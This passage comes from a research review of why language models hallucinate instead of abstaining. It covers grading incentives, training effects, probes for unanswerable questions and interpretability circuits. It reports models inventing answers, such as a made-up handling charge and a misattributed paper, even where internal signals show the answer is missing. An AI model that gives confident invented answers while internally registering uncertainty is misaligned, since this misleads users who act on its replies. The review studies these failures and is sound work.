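Accuracy is in percentage points, and each share runs from 0 to 1. Learning unknown facts thus lowered accuracy about as much as learning known facts raised it. It also lowered accuracy on kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism from other work, in which learning a new fact makes the name in the answer more likely even in unrelated contexts.

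But either stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. The study also covers only one model and only short answers. It measures how often a model gets answerable questions wrong, so it does not show directly that new facts make models answer unanswerable questions.

Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". When training was stopped at the best moment, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 right, 22 wrong and 41 declined, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong for the ordinary model. The ordinary model gets more questions right, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −14 and the abstaining model +14. This is the conflict that Kalai and colleagues describe, in a case where researchers did change the training.

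Preference training usually comes next. People compare pairs of replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested whether reward models respond to confidence itself by attaching a high or low confidence score to the same reply. Every reward model tested was biased towards the high-confidence version, to varying degrees. Language models trained this way also stated too much confidence across five datasets.

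A model can therefore get more reward by stating higher confidence, without improving its answer. But this finding is about confidence scores, and a reward model that favors high ones might still rate "I don't know" above an invented answer.

The most direct evidence on grading comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on competition maths. With each question, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. In the ordinary training, a right answer earned 1 point. Every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned 0, as on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

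This training reduced abstention in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of unanswerable maths word problems before training and 8% after it. One problem was to find the number that somebody had erased from a list of consecutive integers. The unanswerable version omitted the fact that the list began with 1. A model with the ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

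Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. They used a language model, o3-mini, to create these by removing information from ordinary problems or making it vague. The table shows how often the trained models abstained on unanswerable maths problems and on SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which are not about maths.

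| Model | Maths, ordinary training | Maths, with 10% unanswerable | SelfAware, ordinary training | SelfAware, with 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 73% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% | 90% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% | 75% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 1% | 16% | 35% |

A small change in what earned points had a very large effect on the three larger models, as the theory predicts. The change usually lowered accuracy on answerable maths problems by up to 5 percentage points, and by up to 10 on a set of only 40 problems.

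The SelfAware figures are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues used only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware, and all their answerable test questions were maths problems. A model that had learned to decline anything that wasn't maths would also have scored close to 100%. They also counted an abstention only if the final answer was "I don't know", so a model that instead explained what was missing got no credit.

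The models abstained less after the training, which matches what Kirichenko and colleagues saw in reasoning models on AbstentionBench. The comparison is cleaner here because the same models were tested before and after the training.

### When the answer is missing from a passage

The theory is about facts missing from the training data. Only some of it applies when the answer is missing from a supplied passage instead, as with a question about a whaling treaty whose name isn't in the passage.

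The general bound allows for prompts, so a prompt could consist of a passage and a question it doesn't answer. The valid reply would be "The passage does not say", and any invented name would be an error. The bound on rare facts covers facts like Ruth's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. It does not apply here, because one can check whether the passage names a treaty. A specialised system was good at judging whether passages answered questions in SQuAD 2.0, so models can learn to do this. When this judgement is easy, err_iiv can be low, and the theory no longer implies a high error rate.

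If a pretrained model still invents a name, the cause is more likely to be a limitation of the model, which is how Kalai and colleagues explain mistakes in counting letters. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The prompt contained the whole word, so no fact was missing. But the model processes text in chunks such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. A reasoning model that spelled the word out got the right answer, 1.

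The general bound also assumes that the training text contains no errors. This assumption is less plausible if "error" means an unsupported answer rather than a false one. People often add things they already know when they answer questions about an article, and a model trained on such answers would learn to do the same.

The argument about grading also applies to unanswerable questions, but less directly. A guess can be lucky only if some answer would earn the point. When a question has no answer, no guess can earn it, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer guessing to abstaining. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest how the habit of guessing could spread to these questions anyway. Their models trained only on answerable problems, where abstaining never earned credit, and then stopped abstaining on unanswerable ones too.

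Searching for documents doesn't remove this incentive. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy-based grading still favours a guess when the search finds no clear answer. They also acknowledge that their framework leaves out questions whose right answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned. The owner's request for a prednisone dose is such a question, because without the dog's weight, the prompt and the reply alone do not show whether 50 mg is wrong.

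### Is hallucination inevitable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no language model used as a general problem solver can avoid hallucinating. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and that of a "ground truth" function, which gives the correct output for every input. They show that language models cannot learn every function that a computer could calculate.

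A diagonal argument is one way to prove this kind of result. We number all the possible models and all the questions, then choose a ground truth whose answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, whose answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from this that step-by-step reasoning cannot stop models from hallucinating, and that they need outside help such as retrieved documents and human checks.

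Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and a calculator to do sums. It would reply "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models that stay calibrated.

The two sides disagree mostly because they define hallucination differently. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, "I don't know" would count as a hallucination whenever the ground truth gives an answer, because it differs from that answer. Kalai and colleagues treat it as a valid reply. A model cannot answer every question correctly, but it can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer some questions.

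The impossibility result also doesn't show how often a model will be wrong, since it holds even if the model answers only one question incorrectly. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) distinguishes in its title between whether errors occur and how often.

However, the database example does not show what a useful chatbot can achieve. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A chatbot could reduce its errors by declining more questions, but it would also decline some it could have answered.

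### Would users accept more abstention?

A company might worry that people will stop using a chatbot that often replies "I don't know". OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but this ranking isn't evidence of what users prefer. Neither version of Kalai and colleagues' paper reports data on user preferences.

The evidence on whether preference training teaches models to guess is indirect and mixed. Reward models learn from people's choices and are biased towards high confidence scores, so people may reward confidence too. People who compare two replies may also be unable to tell that one is invented, and so may choose it over an honest "I don't know" and regret it later. However, Muhamed and colleagues found that preference training made OLMo 2 models better at declining flawed questions.

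For every 100 SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 2 fewer right answers than o4-mini and 49 fewer wrong ones, and declined to answer 51 more. Users who check the answers elsewhere might prefer o4-mini, since a wrong guess does them little harm. For users who act on whatever the model tells them, avoiding 49 wrong answers would probably matter far more than losing 2 right ones.

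## Does a model register internally that a question has no answer?

A model that invents a name for the 1937 whaling treaty may have processed the question exactly as it would an answerable one, or its internal activity may have differed without affecting the reply. The reply alone is not enough to tell which happened. The difference matters for remedies, because a developer can use an existing internal signal that a question has no answer, but would have to train the model to produce one if it were missing.

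Slobodkin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with four experiments on three open models: Flan-T5 (11 billion weights), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion). They used SQuAD 2.0 and their short-context versions of Natural Questions and MuSiQue, so every question came with a passage.

### Telling the model that it may decline

The first experiment added one sentence to the prompt. The ordinary prompt told the model to answer the question from the passage. The other version also gave a hint: "If it cannot be answered based on the passage, reply 'unanswerable'." (For MuSiQue, the hint asked for "N/A" instead.)

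The hint raised Flan-T5's F1 on Natural Questions from 5.7 to 85.6, only slightly above the roughly 82 that a model would score by declining every question. Flan-T5 was not declining everything, though, because it still gave exactly the right answer to 56% of the answerable questions, down from 66% without the hint. The gain on SQuAD 2.0 is more convincing, since F1 rose from 37.3 to 91.5 and declining every question would score about 67.

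Slobodkin and colleagues report that the hint lowered scores on answerable questions by 8.3% on average. This drop is relative, and in their detailed results it equals about 7 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap with the reference answer. The loss ranged from 1.5 points for Flan-UL2 on SQuAD to 15.9 for OPT-IML on Natural Questions.

The wording of the hint also mattered. Of the three versions tested, "If you don't know the answer, reply 'IDK'" did worst for every model on every test, perhaps because it refers to the model's knowledge instead of the passage.

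A hint still helps much newer models. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Knowing When Not to Answer: Cross-Domain and Multi-Turn Generalization of Latent Underspecification Signals*, which shares only its main title with the paper by Madhusudhan and colleagues. Without a hint, the models responded correctly to 32–43% of questions, counting a refusal to answer an unanswerable question as correct. A one-line instruction to abstain where appropriate raised this to 58–66%.

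Hints work less well on false premises. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 240 questions from CREPE, a collection of questions asked on Reddit. Half of the 240 rested on a false assumption. With an ordinary prompt, the model explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. When prompted to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. One objection was that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

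Hints work on passage questions, which shows that a model can often detect a missing answer when the prompt raises the possibility. But the hint also changes what the model computes, so this result doesn't show that the model detects missing answers without it. In their other experiments, Slobodkin and colleagues therefore looked for signs of detection under the ordinary prompt.

### Abstentions among the less likely replies

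Beam search generates text by developing several possible replies at once and keeping the k most probable. Normally it outputs only the top one. Slobodkin and colleagues looked through all k for a reply such as "unanswerable" or "unknown", and counted the model as abstaining if they found one.

With k set to 3, this raised Flan-UL2's F1 on SQuAD from 50.1 to 65.4. Larger values of k produced more abstentions. A long enough list might include "unknown" for any question, so it is important to check the effect on answerable questions. For those, replacing the top reply with an abstention from the list lowered the score by at most 8.7 points, and usually by much less. An abstention was therefore more likely to be in the list when the passage lacked the answer.

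### Reading the signal with a probe

A language model processes text in successive layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model and test, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions. Each probe used only the final layer's activations for the first token of the reply.

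The table compares the probes with the models' own replies. All figures are F1 scores for finding unanswerable questions.

| Model and test | Replies without hint | Replies with hint | Probe without hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 |
| Flan-T5, Natural Questions | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 |
| Flan-T5, MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Flan-UL2, SQuAD 2.0 | 46.3 | 92.3 | 90.4 |
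| Flan-UL2, Natural Questions | 13.8 | 83.9 | 87.3 |
| Flan-UL2, MuSiQue | 6.8 | 67.3 | 78.3 |
| OPT-IML, SQuAD 2.0 | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 |
| OPT-IML, Natural Questions | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| OPT-IML, MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 |

Every probe scored above 75, even where the model's replies almost never acknowledged that the answer was missing. On Natural Questions, the probes beat always abstaining by only about 4 to 6 points. The margin is at least 16 points on SQuAD and 18 on MuSiQue, so those two tests provide better evidence.

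Slobodkin and colleagues also plotted the activations in three dimensions. Unanswerable questions that a model had wrongly answered formed a group between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones it had correctly declined. They suggest that this middle position reflects uncertainty.

The final layer is an awkward place to look for a hidden signal, however, because the model converts that layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next word. The probe may have been detecting that "unanswerable" was almost the model's first word, which would fit the beam search results. That would still be a sign that the question was unanswerable, but it would lie in the replies the model nearly gave rather than deeper in its processing.

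### Removing the signal

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Another probe might read the length of the passage from the same activations, even if length had no effect on the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it in the activations and see whether the replies change.

Slobodkin and colleagues erased this distinction with a method that changes the activations as little as possible while preventing a linear classifier from separating answerable from unanswerable questions. They applied it to Flan-UL2's final layer as the model chose the first token of its reply to a SQuAD question. The model's F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2. When they also searched the three most probable replies for an abstention, F1 fell from 65.4 to 32.7, so the erasure had also removed many abstentions ranked below the top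 reply.

Judging from their published scores, Flan-UL2 abstained on about 33% of the unanswerable questions before the erasure and 18% after it. Exact answers to answerable questions fell much less, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure did some general damage. This is good evidence that the erased information contributed to abstaining, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and it mainly concerns questions the model had declined before the erasure. It doesn't show what the information did when the model invented an answer.

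### Turning abstention up and down

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, ran a more thorough test of use on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Instead of training a classifier, they averaged the activations for unanswerable questions and subtracted the average for answerable ones:

v = mean activations (unanswerable) − mean activations (answerable)

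The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. They calculated one for each layer at several token positions after the question. They then added each candidate to the model's activations and measured the average of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the reply begins with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The direction with the highest value became the detector. To score a new question, they measured how far its activations, h, extend along that direction:

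score = h · v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to a length of 1. A question counts as unanswerable if its score is above a threshold.

The chosen directions came from near the middle of each network, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 26 or 27 of 48 in Gemma. The signal is therefore present before the final layer, where a probe might only be picking up the next word.

Adding the direction at high strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, averaged across models and datasets. Subtracting it reduced this to 19.4%. But adding it also made the models abstain on 95.2% of *answerable* questions, so it acts as a general control for abstaining, partly because of how Lavi and colleagues chose it. They also included a hint about abstaining in every prompt, so their results don't show how strong the signal is without one.

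### Is the probe learning quirks of the dataset?

If the people who wrote a dataset's unanswerable questions favoured certain words, a probe might also succeed by learning those words instead of anything about missing answers. One check is to train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, which is unlikely to have the same quirks of wording.

Slobodkin and colleagues found that F1 fell when they did this but stayed well above the score of a first-layer probe. They concluded that the probes had mostly found something more abstract than the quirks of one dataset. But the first layer is a weak baseline, because its activations depend only on the token itself and contain no information about the question.

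Later results vary with the method. The trained classifier used by Lavi and colleagues found far fewer of the unanswerable questions on datasets it wasn't trained on, with an average drop of 30.2%. The drop was only 7.4% for their direction, which is the difference between two averages. A likely reason is that a classifier can use any feature that separates its training examples, while the direction has less freedom to do so.

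Even the direction needed a new threshold when it was applied to a different dataset. The direction derived from MuSiQue in Llama detected only 37% of the unanswerable questions in RepLiQA, a set of questions about specially written documents that aren't on the web. After Lavi and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled RepLiQA questions, it detected 91%, while still correctly classifying 91% of the answerable ones. So the direction already ranked the questions well, but the original threshold was in the wrong place. A company with a new kind of document would need its own labelled questions to set the threshold.

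Some apparent errors came from wrong labels in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues checked 100 misclassified questions by hand and found that 26 were mislabeled. For example, a dataset marked a question about where in the body the ileum is as unanswerable, although the passage described the ileum as the final part of the small intestine.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. Answerability probes on Gemma 2 varied widely in how well they performed on new datasets. The paper also tested sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features without using labels. These features did worse than the probes on familiar data and transferred inconsistently to new data.

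Kamiński and colleagues control best for wording. They tested six recent open models, including Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On MuSiQue, where the two versions of a question differ only in the passage, a classifier given only which words appeared had an AUROC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. Yet probes trained on SQuAD and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, scored between 0.77 and 0.90. Quirks of wording can't easily explain these scores, although the probes might partly be detecting that a substituted paragraph fits poorly with the others.

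#### Other kinds of unanswerable question

The same signal might not cover questions that nobody can answer or that contain a false premise. The table shows how well probes transferred from one collection to another. SUM and UMWP are sets of maths problems, some of which lack necessary information.

| Trained on → tested on | AUROC across models | Study |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD ↔ MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 | Kamiński and colleagues |
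| SUM ↔ UMWP | 0.77–0.97 | Kamiński and colleagues |
| Maths problems ↔ SQuAD | 0.38–0.94 | Kamiński and colleagues |
| SelfAware → SUM | 0.46–0.57 | Kamiński and colleagues |
| SelfAware → CREPE | 0.65–0.70 | Wagner |

The probes transferred reliably between questions that were unanswerable for the same reason. Transfer between questions with missing numbers and questions with missing passages depended heavily on the model and the layer probed.

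SelfAware, a dataset with unanswerable questions such as "Are we alone in the universe?", is a poor test of internal signals because its answerable questions come from different sources and differ in style. Wagner found that probes on five models scored between 0.97 and 0.99, but a classifier that saw only the words of the question scored 0.87. In tests by Kamiński and colleagues, a words-only classifier scored 0.94.

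Kamiński and colleagues consider it unresolved whether models represent unknowable facts separately from missing information. The failure to transfer from SelfAware to maths might suggest separate representations, but transfer improved noticeably in three of the six models after the team removed the part of the activations that the wording could predict.

CREPE is harder because its sound and flawed questions come from the same website. Wagner's word-based classifier scored only 0.59 on it, while probes and averaged directions scored between 0.69 and 0.78. So models have some internal sign of a false premise, but it is much weaker than the SelfAware scores suggest. Even at 0.78, a flawed question would get a lower score than a sound one in about one pair out of five.

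Wagner also tested whether the SelfAware signal merely reflects the model's ignorance. Wagner trained a probe without the answerable questions that the model had got wrong, and the probe still grouped them with the ones it had got right rather than with the unanswerable ones. This suggests that "nobody knows" and "the model doesn't know" look different internally. But the answerable questions came from the same sources whether the model got them right or wrong, so style could again explain part of the result.

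Probes trained on single questions also could not reliably detect when a model had enough information during a conversation. Kamiński and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user reveals the necessary details one message at a time, as the dog's owner might give the dose first and the weight later. At the middle and late layers, where these probes normally work best, they scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on three of the four models tested.

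### Do reasoning models notice what is missing?

Researchers can look for signs of detection while a reasoning model is still working. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five reasoning models on SUM, which pairs the unanswerable maths problems from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* with their answerable originals. They prompted the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked necessary information.

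Even so, the models often answered or kept working until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens. In one case, a model invented a $9.99 handling charge to calculate the savings on an appliance. In another, a model repeatedly wrote that the problem didn't define the operation ⊗, but never stopped. The table shows the outcomes for 284 unanswerable problems and how well a probe separated answerable problems from unanswerable ones.

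| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Never finished | Probe AUROC, SUM | Probe AUROC, UMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 28% | 55% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 25% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 25% | 38% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 17% | 36% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 18% | 28% | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Liu and colleagues trained the probes on activations from the reasoning for 2,000 pairs of SUM problems. The scores on UMWP therefore measure transfer, though only to another set of maths problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most were right more than 80% of the time by the end.

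Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the runs that never finished produced "I don't know" during at least one interruption, as did a smaller share of the runs that ended in an invented answer. Because a model interrupted repeatedly could give that reply by chance, they also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often explained correctly. But the request reveals that something is wrong, so a correct explanation shows that a model can find a flaw after a hint, not that it had noticed the flaw unaided.

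The probe results have a similar weakness. If a model has just written that a length is missing, its activations will reflect those words, and the probe may only be picking up what the model wrote. Kamiński and colleagues also tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B using only activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their probe scored 0.87 on SUM, compared with 0.91 using the full reasoning, so a good part of the signal was already present at that point.

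### Does a readable signal amount to knowledge?

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models "err knowingly", with a mismatch between what they recognise and what they reply. Slobodkin and colleagues mostly make the more modest claim that models "encode" answerability, which fits the evidence better. A probe learns which combination of activations to look for from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, which the model does not have when it replies. Some of the probe's accuracy in telling the questions apart may therefore come from its training on those labels rather than from the model.

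The usual defence of probing is that a linear probe is too simple to compute much itself. Slobodkin and colleagues call their results a lower bound, because a model could also encode answerability in ways that a linear probe would miss. Their erasure test and the steering by Lavi and colleagues add evidence that the signal affects replies. Kamiński and colleagues ran no such test and say that their probes show only a correlation. None of this establishes that a model can recognise unanswerable questions in general, especially since the signal often fails to carry over from one kind of question to another. Which components of the model determine whether it answers is a separate question.

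The signal can be useful even if it doesn't count as knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, Wagner used a probe to choose which CREPE questions would include an instruction to look for a false assumption. The model then challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. When the same number of questions were chosen at random to include the instruction, those rates were 26% and 20%.

Kamiński and colleagues had less success when they used a probe to decide whether the model should answer. The models handled between 52% and 61% of single questions correctly, better than with no intervention but 5 to 9 percentage points worse than with the one-line instruction to abstain. Each probe had been trained on other kinds of question, and the threshold did not carry over to new ones. In the two models they examined closely, the probe blocked at least 94% of the maths problems, half of which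 were answerable, and none of the SQuAD questions.

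## Why does a model answer despite internal signs that it cannot?

A probe can often detect that an answer is missing even when the model goes on to invent one. Researchers have proposed two explanations. One is that recognising a name in the question switches off abstention, even though the model lacks the fact it needs. The other is that parts of the network that favour answering act early, while the parts that favour abstaining act too late and too weakly to reverse their effect.

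Both explanations refer to the parts of a layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, which the model converts after the last layer into a score for each possible next token. A feature is a pattern in the activations that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as the name of a sport.

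### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, about basketball players, films, songs and cities. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They dropped the names in between.

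They then used sparse autoencoders to break the activations at the end of each name into features, and scored each feature:

score = share of unknown names on which it is active − share of known names on which it is active

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for a "known" feature. To find general features, they picked the ones with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of name. The best features were in the middle layers. The top "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and the top "known" feature was active on the real versions of such names. The "unknown" features were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

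On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline almost every question. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights so that no component could produce the feature, the model declined far fewer. Strengthening the "known" feature made the model decline only slightly less often overall, but it could lead the model to make up an answer. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer after the change. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also had to add the features at about twice the size of the model's normal activations, so the results are better evidence of what the features can do when amplified than of what they do in ordinary use.

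Part of the effect comes from changes in attention. Some later attention heads move facts from the name to the end of the question, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced this attention even for a known name. An unfamiliar name may therefore make the model more likely to abstain and also leave it with fewer facts for an answer.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in models that had only been pretrained, but the same features controlled abstention in the chat versions. This suggests that post-training connected abstention to a kind of recognition the models already had.

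A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a particular question about it. In a separate search, the researchers set aside the questions a chat model declined and looked for features that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73. It also appeared in ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. So there was a fairly weak sign of a coming mistake before the model began its answer.

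### A default that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model that replaced its MLPs with 30 million features, and traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. They then tested the resulting hypotheses by changing features in the original model.

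Lindsey and colleagues first tested the model on an unknown name. Given only the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. Features active in nearly any chat fed directly into a group of "can't answer" features, which led to the apology. The researchers concluded that the assistant declines to answer by default, and that something has to switch this default off before it can answer.

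When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". The table shows what happened when the researchers changed these features.

| Question | Ordinary reply | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Apology | Strengthen "known answer" | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
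| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Strengthen "unknown name" | Still no abstention |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Abstention | Strengthen "known answer" | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Weaken "known answer" | Eventually an abstention |

The last row matters most because the hallucination occurred without any intervention. The model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. Apparently the model recognised his name, and this suppressed abstention even though it had no correct title to give. The name of Batson, a less familiar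 researcher, didn't activate those features.

If this is right, a half-familiar name is riskier than an unfamiliar one, but Lindsey and colleagues did not test that across a large set of names. They ask whether the features reflect knowledge of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the name, and the Karpathy example looks more like a guess.

The third row of the table does not fit the account well. If unfamiliarity promotes abstention, strengthening the "unknown name" features should have had some chance of producing it. The other changes also worked only at strengths that were high compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. The method also treats the model's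 attention patterns as fixed, so it could not have found the effect on attention that Ferrando and colleagues report.

Two teams using different methods on different models found features for known and unknown names that affect whether a model answers. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) later used such features to make models forget information, but did not replicate the finding. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect support. It searched 32,768 features of a small model and found one that produces the opening word of its refusals, but no equivalent for wrong answers. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing. This is roughly what one would expect if models invent answers by default when nothing triggers abstention, although the search may have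 missed a feature.

### The contest over the first word

Names play no special part in the account by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They measure how strongly a model leans towards answering just before it writes anything. They list 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "Cannot", and count every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is:

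Δ = score of the strongest answering token − score of the strongest abstaining token

If "The" scores 12 and "Unknown" scores 10, the margin is +2, and "The" is about seven times as likely. A negative margin means the model leans towards abstaining. The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

Because the final scores come from a running total, the margin can be divided among the components that contributed to it:

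Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Each v is the contribution of one attention head or MLP, and κ is a remainder that belongs to none of them. Nguyen and colleagues calculate v by measuring how much what the component adds to the total raises the answering token's score relative to the abstaining token's. They hold the model's final rescaling step fixed because the parts would not add up otherwise. If early components contribute +5 and late ones −3, the margin is +2 and the model answers.

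They applied this to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and Known-Unknown Questions. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin on the answering side.

The paper treats this as a failure to abstain strongly enough. Its detailed results are more mixed, because the models also leaned towards abstaining on about 29% of the *answerable* questions. The table shows how much the models differed.

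| Model | Unanswerable, but leaned towards answering | Answerable, but leaned towards abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 25% |
| Phi-4 14B | 16% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11% | 45% |
| Average of all ten | 27% | 29% |

Ministral abstains too little, but Qwen wrongly leaned towards abstaining four times as often as it wrongly leaned towards answering. Much of the trouble in these models is that the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions imperfectly, which a stronger push towards abstention would not fix.

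The list of first words also misclassifies some replies. One passage said that many of Labour's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asked whose key figures *had* returned. Ministral 3 3B replied that Labour's key figures did not return. Nguyen and colleagues count this as an unsupported answer, but it reads more like a correction of the question, which would count as an abstention under AbstentionBench.

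### Which components favour an answer?

To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues picked out 72 to 87 candidates in each model and gave each one a gate, a number from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They then did the following:

1. They adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they put pressure on every gate to open. They called a component "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed.
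3. Starting again from the result of step 1, they put pressure on every gate to close. They called a component "commitment-promoting" (here, "answer-promoting") if its gate stayed open.

The paper classed components that simply followed the pressure as irrelevant. Its Commit-Abstain Circuit consists of the remaining components that received the same label in at least eight of ten runs. The circuit contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's heads and MLPs, with a median of 5.2%. The sum of its contributions had the same sign as the full margin for 88% of questions. For the Labour question, one of the exceptions, the circuit's contributions came to −5.2 but the full margin was +1.4, so the rest of the network must have pushed the model towards answering.

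On unanswerable questions, the running total moved towards answering through the first 80% of the network, whether or not the model ended up abstaining. When the model abstained, the total then dropped sharply below zero. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through, and the drop that followed was too small to reverse the move towards answering.

The positions of the labelled components give weaker support. The paper reports that in the first 60–70% of every model, answer-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones by more than two to one. Its detailed figures show a ratio that high in only four of the ten models. Still, all ten had more answer-promoting than abstention-promoting components in that portion, even those with fewer overall, so answer-promoting components do seem to come earlier.

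The labels are harder to defend. A gate stays open in step 3 if the component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a component helps to tell the two kinds of question apart, but it doesn't necessarily favour answering. One that contributed −0.5 on answerable questions and −3 on unanswerable ones would be labelled "answer-promoting", although it pushes towards abstention on both. In their appendix, Nguyen and colleagues give the reverse example of a component that contributes +0.3 on answerable questions and +1.5 on unanswerable ones. It is labelled "abstention-promoting", although it pushes towards answering on both.

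### Removing and amplifying the components

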